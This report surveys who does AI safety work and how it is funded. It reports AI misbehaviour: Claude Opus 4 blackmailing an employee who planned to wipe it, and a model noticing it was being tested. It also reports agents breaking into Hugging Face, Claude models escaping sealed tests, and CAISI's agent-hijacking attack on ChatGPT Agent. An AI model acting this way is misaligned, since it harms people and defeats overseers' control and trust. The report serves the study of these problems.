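# Who should do AI safety work: companies, independent evaluators or universities, and what governments and funders should pay for

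## Where AI safety work is done and how the question arose

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers never intended. Papers differ on which harms it covers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) concentrates on "AI existential safety", the prevention of harms on the scale of human extinction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes stolen models, fraud and users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. People work on AI safety at the companies that build the most capable models, at outside bodies that study or assess those models, and at universities. These groups differ in what they can see, who pays them and how freely they can publish, so a funder's choice among them affects what the money buys.

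### What happens in each place

Frontier companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and people in the field often call them labs. Internal safety work is the research, testing and engineering that a frontier company's own staff do. In the weeks before a release, that mostly means testing the new model for dangerous skills, deciding how worrying the results are, and building safeguards to match. A company describes this testing in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, judged that none reached that level in AI self-improvement, and gave each its own safeguards. OpenAI set the thresholds itself, in its Preparedness Framework, and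 also decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

A third-party evaluator is a private or public body outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its safety practices. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the same family. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, a channel for sending a model queries and receiving its answers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR then ran the model on a standard set of software tasks. Its staff worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up before publication.

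Some third-party evaluators are state institutes, government bodies that evaluate AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security holes. The team at first thought the holes were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

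University researchers more often start with a model that anyone can download. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a model's internal activity looks different when it outputs a false statement. She downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). She feeds it true and false sentences, records its internal activity, and trains a small classifier to tell from that activity which sentences are true. If the classifier works, she can alter the model and try again. She doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, and no company lawyer reviews her draft before she publishes it.

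The student has white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, training data or internal workings. She can inspect the weights and internal workings. Black-box access means being able only to query a model and read its replies. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol fell somewhere between the two. In a survey of the practice, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025. The student can therefore inspect her model more closely than most professional evaluators can inspect theirs, but hers is a different and usually less capable model.

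The roles of companies, independent evaluators and universities overlap. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so each company's staff temporarily served as the other's outside evaluators. The overlap is more lasting with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to that of its staff.

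### Research, assurance and implementation

"Safety work" also covers different tasks, and the best place for one may be a poor place for another. Research is finding things out, assurance is checking a claim that somebody else wants to rely on, and implementation is changing the product.

The ChatGPT Agent case shows the difference between research, assurance and implementation. CAISI's team was doing research when it worked out that an attacker could combine ordinary software flaws with an agent hijack. If a bank had asked the team whether the product was safe to install, answering would have been assurance. Fixing the flaws was implementation, which only OpenAI could do. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta before founding the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy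 & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Independence matters most for assurance, because a company's word that its own model is safe does little to reassure someone who already distrusts the company. A discovery about how models deceive people is useful whoever makes it, as long as others can check it. A good argument for moving assurance out of the companies therefore doesn't by itself justify moving research out, but people on both sides of the debate tend to confuse the two.

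The label "independent evaluator" can cover different kinds of work. In November 2026 OpenAI gave it to four organisations that would work with its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models covertly act against their developers. It will provide assurance by assessing whether OpenAI's models could do this and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training for debugging and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may be just as valuable as Apollo's, but it looks more like help with building the product than a check on it.

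Evaluations and audits differ in a similar way. An evaluation tests what a model can or tends to do, while an audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. A model could pass every evaluation while its developer ignored half of its own security rules, and only an audit would reveal that. Usage varies, however. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) blurs this distinction by describing third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence for, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "frontier AI auditing" for a rigorous combination of both, based on deep access to non-public information.

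They thought that no frontier AI audits meeting that last definition existed yet at the end of 2025. The closest example they had was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They rated that review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of which it could have obtained by testing the model alone.

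Audits also raise the question of who vouches for the auditor. One answer is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses or recognises to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another, a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its reason is that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.

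### From philosophy departments to company offices

For roughly its first decade, the field needed almost no equipment because its questions were philosophical and later mathematical. Researchers asked what a highly capable agent would want and how to specify a goal for it safely. The field's oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the founding in 2000, while *A genealogy of AI safety*, a catalogue of 323 dated events in the field, puts it in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005.

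Several new institutions followed in the mid-2010s. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. OpenAI looks strange on that list now, but its place there was natural enough at the time that Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant donor (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave it $30 million for general support in March 2017.

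Training models then became expensive. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a handful of specialised chips could train a language model less than a decade ago, but a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. The companies that could pay kept their best models closed, and many researchers who wanted to study them joined those companies. Safety work also developed outside universities for reasons other than cost. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off AI safety as "very fringe". Many safety researchers found university publishing too slow for a subject that changed every few months, and some set up non-profits instead.

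As safety work moved into companies, it raised the suspicion of safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety work mainly for its effect on reputation. The publication Transformer applies the word to executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then cite their own safety research as a reason to let them build it first. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the non-profit and academic work that competes with the companies for staff. The suspicion is worth taking seriously even if a company acts in good faith, because its priorities can change. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the two leaders left.

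Separate evaluators appeared at about the same time. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and Apollo Research followed in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the first arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. It also repeats a warning from the evaluation of GPT-4 that, to judge the model reliably, evaluators would need to experiment on the version OpenAI released and train it further themselves. In 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments set up their own institutes to do similar testing. Both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The institutes relied on voluntary agreements with the companies for access, but Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

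### The incidents of 2026

Outside assessment was mainly a concern for specialists until the summer of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got out of tests that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of outside organisations.

These events exposed a weakness in the usual arrangement, in which an evaluator sees a finished model shortly before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had something to gain from this conclusion, since it was by then taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is hard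 to dispute.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has office space, company hardware and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI's November programme gave its four assessors narrower access, and several safety researchers complained that it fell well short of the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

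By then outside assessment was also a political demand. OpenAI had endorsed a bill that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted government reviews before release, and argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). In an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The poll combined the two subjects, so it is weak evidence that voters care about audits in particular.

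### The question

Frontier companies will do some safety work whatever anyone else decides, because they have products to sell, customers to reassure and, increasingly, governments to satisfy. So it isn't very useful to ask which kind of organization does the best work on average, or how an ideal world would divide it. Funders also risk crowding out, which means paying for work that a company would otherwise have paid for itself. If a foundation buys a test that a company was about to commission, for example, it saves the company money without making anyone safer.

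The practical question is therefore where the next researcher, grant or public budget line should go, given what companies will do anyway.

Those who favour companies argue that the people who train a model are best placed to find its faults and are the only ones who can fix them. Supporters of independent evaluators, private or public, argue that nobody should have to rely on a company's assessment of itself. The case for universities is that they can pursue questions with no commercial use, publish what they find, and train people whom companies and evaluators want to hire.

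Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute how much valuable safety work needs access that only a frontier company can give, and whether companies study and publish things that would embarrass them. It is unclear whether an evaluator who depends on a company for access, and sometimes for money, can reach a verdict the company dislikes and still be invited back. Nobody has a good measure of how much an extra grant to a company, evaluator or university adds beyond the work that would have happened without it.

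## How people, papers and money are divided today

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers, so funders deciding where to add more have to rely on a 2025 count of people at AI safety organisations, a 2026 classification of conference papers, and the budgets and grants that institutions have announced. These sources give different pictures, partly because they use different definitions of "AI safety" and partly because each one misses a different group.

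### People

The 2025 field count came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety (two half-time researchers count as one) and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. For 2025, the author found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The totals are therefore sums of guesses, many of them round numbers, but every guess is published, so anyone can dispute it.

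The technical list has 70 entries, a few of which had closed by 2025. It labels them by research topic, but most are easy to sort by type of employer. Frontier companies have about 90 people: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Smaller companies have about 75, including 29 at Goodfire. Sixteen university groups have about 130, the largest being the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20. State bodies have about 50, nearly all at the UK AI Security Institute. Non-profits have the remaining 280 or so, which would make them the largest employers of technical safety researchers.

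The non-profit figure is too high because the list counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Removing either entry brings the total down to between 240 and 270. The total also includes 20 people at MATS, which trains early-career researchers by pairing them with mentors, many of whom work elsewhere. Even so, non-profits still have many more people than the other groups on these numbers.

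The non-technical side of the list has 489 people at 45 organisations. The European AI Office has the most, with 50, followed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, with 40. Only 20 of the 489 work at frontier companies, 10 at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind. One reader pointed out that the list omits Anthropic, which has a governance team.

The more serious problem is how the count covers universities. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which leaves out anyone who does safety research under another name. The doctoral student from the previous section may be counted if her supervisor's group has "AI safety" in its name, but not if he runs an ordinary natural language processing group, even though her work is the same. The author conceded the point and offered a similar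 case, a researcher who splits the week evenly between alignment methods and benchmarks and is not counted at all.

The error is larger for universities than for non-profits. Non-profits that depend on AI safety grants have a strong reason to put the phrase on their front page, while tenured computer science professors have little reason to use it, so the count misses much of the university work. It can also understate the size of the university groups it includes. The list gives 10 technical full-time equivalents for the Berkeley researcher's own centre, but he put the number at about 18. He also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that use the label.

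The count is also too high in places. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge. A staff member replied that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of highly advanced AI. These corrections suggest that the count gives the right order of magnitude for the whole field, but any one sector's share calculated from it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

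One entry can be checked against an official figure, which shows that the errors can be large. The count listed 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute in September 2025. The annual report of its then parent department, DSIT (2026), says the institute had grown to over 100 in the year to March 2026. Hiring in the intervening months may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

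### What companies disclose about staff and computing power

No such check exists for the frontier companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear to publish neither a regular headcount of their safety staff nor the share of their computing power that safety work uses. The best-known figure is still the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team, but a pledge doesn't show how much was used. System cards are evidence that testing took place, but they don't show how many people or chips it required.

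The estimate of 90 people at frontier companies is based on what an outsider could find online about firms that CNBC (2026) describes as employing thousands. It includes nobody at xAI, which is missing from both lists. xAI may have almost no safety staff, or the author may not have found them.

Frontier companies have about one in seven technical safety researchers on the current count. If they actually had 300, and the rest of the list were right, their share would be more than a third. The evidence can therefore support either the view that companies already dominate the field or the view that non-profits do.

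A company that wanted to publish the figure would have to decide what to include. Engineers who train a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions are doing safety work, but they are also finishing a commercial product. Security staff who protect a model's weights from theft belong in the total if safety covers stolen models, as Brundage and colleagues think it does, but not if it means only preventing human extinction. Computing power is also hard to classify, since a single training run can make a model both more useful and better behaved. But companies solve similar problems whenever they report research and development spending, and a rough figure with a stated definition would be far better than none.

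Companies also support outside work in ways that don't appear in headcounts or budgets. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Neither METR nor the companies have published a value for these tokens. They could be worth a lot at list prices, because METR runs models through long software tasks many times.

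### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people because conferences publish lists of what they accept. The 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. These are the leading conferences in machine learning, where conferences matter more than journals. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; general capabilities; ethics and fairness; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability.

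It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), with that year's NeurIPS still to come. The number rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370.

The number of safety papers, like the number of people, depends heavily on what is classed as safety. The classification includes papers on making image classifiers resistant to small malicious changes, under "adversarial robustness". That was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and has 298 papers overall, most of which many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk would leave out. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has since become the largest topic, with 657 papers. The people who built the classification acknowledge that it includes narrow papers with only a vague connection to realistic dangers. They considered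 scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models were bad at assigning the scores.

To find out who was behind the safety papers, they made a second pass through the full texts of about 2,300 of them, searching the first page and the acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention, and identified the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

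The ranking depends heavily on how papers are counted. By lead organisation, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When any affiliation counts, the companies come first, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The rules for assigning a lead explain much of the difference. If four university researchers write a paper with one colleague at DeepMind, the paper counts towards DeepMind's total by affiliation but not its total as leader, because a company leads a paper only if its own authors do. If a MATS trainee writes a paper under a mentor at Anthropic and thanks MATS in the acknowledgments, MATS can be credited as the lead organisation, because the rules treat a training programme as the host even if it appears nowhere else in the paper. The classifier was also designed to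 be generous to organisations other than companies, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-written or mentored.

The ranking by lead organisation is a better guide to who ran the projects, and the ranking by affiliation shows how often company researchers contributed to them. DeepMind's staff evidently put a good deal of effort into papers led by others. Even by affiliation, the three companies' totals add up to only 232, and some papers must be counted more than once, so the companies had an author on at most about a tenth of the conference safety papers.

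Most of the literature comes from outside the field's own institutions. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or about 16%. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of affiliations by the builders' estimate, but correcting for that would raise the share by only a percentage point or two. The safety organisations published more each year, but researchers with no visible tie to them increased their output much faster, as language models became the main subject of machine learning and their misbehaviour became an ordinary research topic.

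The classification doesn't sort the other 804 papers by employer. Some will have come from technology companies that aren't on the list, but most probably came from university departments, which write a large part of what these conferences accept. If so, the 130 university researchers in the field count are a small fraction of the academics who publish on safety, even allowing for the looser definition. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that the subject is now a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students.

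Conference papers have the opposite gap. Much of the work by non-profits and companies comes out as reports, blog posts and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review), partly because even the fastest conferences take about three months, as Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer. The topic totals are consistent with this. Across eight years, the classification found only 9 papers on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its users, and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Redwood Research, a non-profit on the field count's list, works mainly on control, so a measure with only 9 papers on that subject can't be capturing what such groups do.

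Universities' share of AI safety work looks small in a count of self-described safety organisations but large in a count of conference papers. It would be a mistake for funders to choose a count because it supports a grant they already want to make.

### Philanthropic money

Private donors fund much of the AI safety work outside companies, because American federal research agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and some point in 2025, according to Transformer. That is at least $100 million a year, and it went to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. The total isn't broken down by type of recipient, so it doesn't show how much philanthropic money reaches universities.

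Acknowledgments in the conference papers give independent evidence of how concentrated this funding is. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in 120 of the safety papers, while the next philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of those the search covered, so Coefficient Giving dominates the philanthropic funding but pays for only a small part of the published research.

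The $205 million is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million general support grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures trends in AI, and its funding is hard to classify. Another of its 2026 grants, for $2.7 million, pays for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker may be very useful to people who make safety policy, but it isn't safety research as either the field count or the paper classification defines it. Including the grant or leaving it out changes a total for "AI safety funding" by millions of dollars.

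The most striking recent sums have gone to evaluators. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the American tax authorities for all of 2024. METR's income almost certainly hasn't grown fivefold, though, because donors may pay these commitments over several years.

METR's own history shows the difference. In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that it would receive about $17 million of a $38 million package for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. That commitment alone was larger than all the contributions METR recorded for 2024. If donors pay out the $71 million over three years, that will be about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 contributions.

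That would still be a lot for an organisation of METR's size. It had 31 people in 2025, according to the field count, and CNBC reports fewer than 50 full-time staff in the autumn of 2026. Staff have grown much more slowly than pledges. This may only be a lag, since money that donors promise in August can't have produced experienced staff by October, but the pattern would look the same if evaluators were short of people more than of funds.

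Private investors have also begun to fund model testing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, its chief executive told CNBC. Adding this money to the grants would be misleading, because investors expect a return and a company that sells comparisons of how models perform at professional tasks may do very little work on dangerous behaviour.

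Adding up donors' gifts and public budgets would also count some money twice. METR lists private foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute as supporters. Part of its income is therefore British public spending, which the institute's budget may already include.

### State institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest figures. It gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares those machines with other researchers, so that sum is a poor measure of how much computing it uses. A further £15 million or more is going, or will go, to outside teams as grants. DSIT's annual report says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

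The budget of October 2026 included an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) gives the same sum. Neither article gives the period the money covers. It would raise the institute's annual funding by a little under half if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. According to Computer Weekly, a minister told Parliament that the institute is also moving from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

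The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget for that year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if CAISI bought no computing power.

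*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, though IFP gives the request as $27 million. Gates and Szakal are officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The administration's plan would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House committee proposed slightly less. Congress had passed neither version when Gates and Szakal presented the figures in June.

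IFP thinks even the larger sum is too small. It costed each task that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI and estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do them all, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP wrote the paper to argue for more funding, but it publishes its staffing assumptions line by line, and $84 million is close to what Britain already spends. It also calculates that matching Britain as a share of government spending would take $850 million, which is a better measure of political priority than of need.

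CAISI may currently be able to do less than its budget suggests. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, reports that the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lacks a permanent leader, has lost staff and has stopped publishing its research. For now, fewer people are doing its testing, and outsiders can't see the results. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report there informally. Some of the people AP spoke to argued that the move might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

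CAISI's headcount is uncertain. The field count lists 10 people there and classes them all under governance, but CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that some of its work is technical.

The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's AI Act, has 50 people on the same non-technical list. This too is an outsider's estimate, and it covers a regulator, whose lawyers and policy officers do different work from the British institute's engineers. The office contracts out some of its technical work, including to METR, which advises it on how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. Comparing its total staff or budget with those of the British and American institutes would therefore be a poor way to judge how much testing each can do.

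### The division in one table

In the table below, "measured" means that an institution reported the figure or someone counted it from records. "Estimated" means that an outsider approximated it, and "unknown" means that these sources are not enough to calculate a total for the sector. Figures for people cover technical staff unless otherwise noted.

| Where the work is done | People | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Money |
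|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Estimated: about 90 | Measured, as a minimum: Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 (any affiliation) | Unknown, as is computing power |
| Smaller companies | Estimated: about 75 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Non-profits | Estimated: 240 to 270 | Measured for MATS: 48 as lead; sector total unknown | Measured for METR: $13.6 million received in 2024, about $71 million pledged in 2026; sector total unknown |
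| State institutes | Measured for AISI: over 100. Estimated, as policy staff: CAISI 10, European AI Office 50 | Unknown | Measured for AISI: £66 million a year. Measured for CAISI: up to $10 million appropriated for 2026, plus a loan |
| Universities | Estimated: about 130, probably much too low | Measured for Mila: 46 as lead; sector total unknown | Unknown |

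## The case for doing most safety work inside the companies

Frontier companies may employ anywhere from a seventh to more than a third of technical safety researchers. People who want that share to grow argue that research makes a model safer only if somebody uses it to change the model, and that only the company that trains the model can do that. Bilal Chughtai wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* just before joining a frontier company's safety team. He says that outsiders affect models indirectly, because the people who train an important model have to read the outsiders' work, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it.

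If the doctoral student who trained a classifier to spot false statements in an open-weight model wants her work to improve ChatGPT, she has to publish it, get OpenAI's attention and hope the method works on a model whose internals she has never seen. A researcher at OpenAI could try the same classifier on an unreleased model, and one of the managers above him would be responsible for persuading colleagues to act on the result. Chughtai adds that the delay in getting outside ideas adopted matters more if very capable AI is only a few years away, because those ideas would have less time to spread.

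Company staff can also intervene at many points in training. OpenAI says it improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model, through changes at several stages. The changes it describes ranged from the mix of data in pre-training, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text, to the grading in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the behaviour the company wants. According to ITPro, the assessors OpenAI named in November can get source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. But OpenAI's staff still decide what to do about anything the assessors find.

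Companies also have more computing power, though this advantage is narrower than people sometimes assume. Chughtai thinks it matters for testing dangerous capabilities, for learning to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, and increasingly for interpretability. One reader of his essay replied that company infrastructure lets researchers run bigger experiments, but that bigger experiments are more of a nuisance than small ones.

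### From a blackmail test to a changed training run

Anthropic's work on "agentic misalignment" is an example of the short route. The term covers harmful actions that a model takes while working on its own with tools such as email. In the best-known test, the model reads a fictional organisation's emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

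Anthropic found the problem in the first alignment assessment it ran while a model family was still in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the gap. Nearly all of the safety data at the time was ordinary chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about AI.

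To reduce misbehaviour, Anthropic's researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of test, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then matched that last result with one twenty-eighth as much data by switching to conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Anthropic has applied the new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

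An outsider could have discovered the blackmail, since models from other companies did similar things in the same tests. But an outsider wouldn't have known that nearly all the safety data came from chats, and couldn't have applied the fix to the next Claude. Anthropic found the problem and changed its production training between the Claude 4 and Claude 4.5 generations.

How well the remedy worked is less certain. Anthropic says in its summary that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic says the model often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust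 the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

The results from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, because Anthropic didn't train those models on imitations of the test. But Anthropic later found other worrying behaviour when it tried a wider range of simulated workplaces. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

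### When AI does the research

If AI systems take over much of safety research, the companies that own the best systems may gain a further advantage. The most direct evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It builds on an experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

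Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then see the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

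The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark.

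For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching.

Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's average is also inflated, because the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and each run's result is the best of many noisy scores. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

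Anthropic's summary says that the methods didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but an appendix to the paper reports that scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The check for lost capability could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues say, but not a smaller decline.

None of this yet requires a frontier company. The target models are free to download, Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, and each agent costs about $4 an hour in Claude fees. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960 plus chip rental, which a university group could afford.

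Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the second experiment without the company's help, because it used an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Chen and colleagues gave this checkpoint to Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

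Once software does the research, how much gets done depends less on hiring and more on chips and access to good models. A frontier company can use its newest model before anyone else, run as many copies as its chips allow, and try the results on that model's successor. The research may also become more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to study them.

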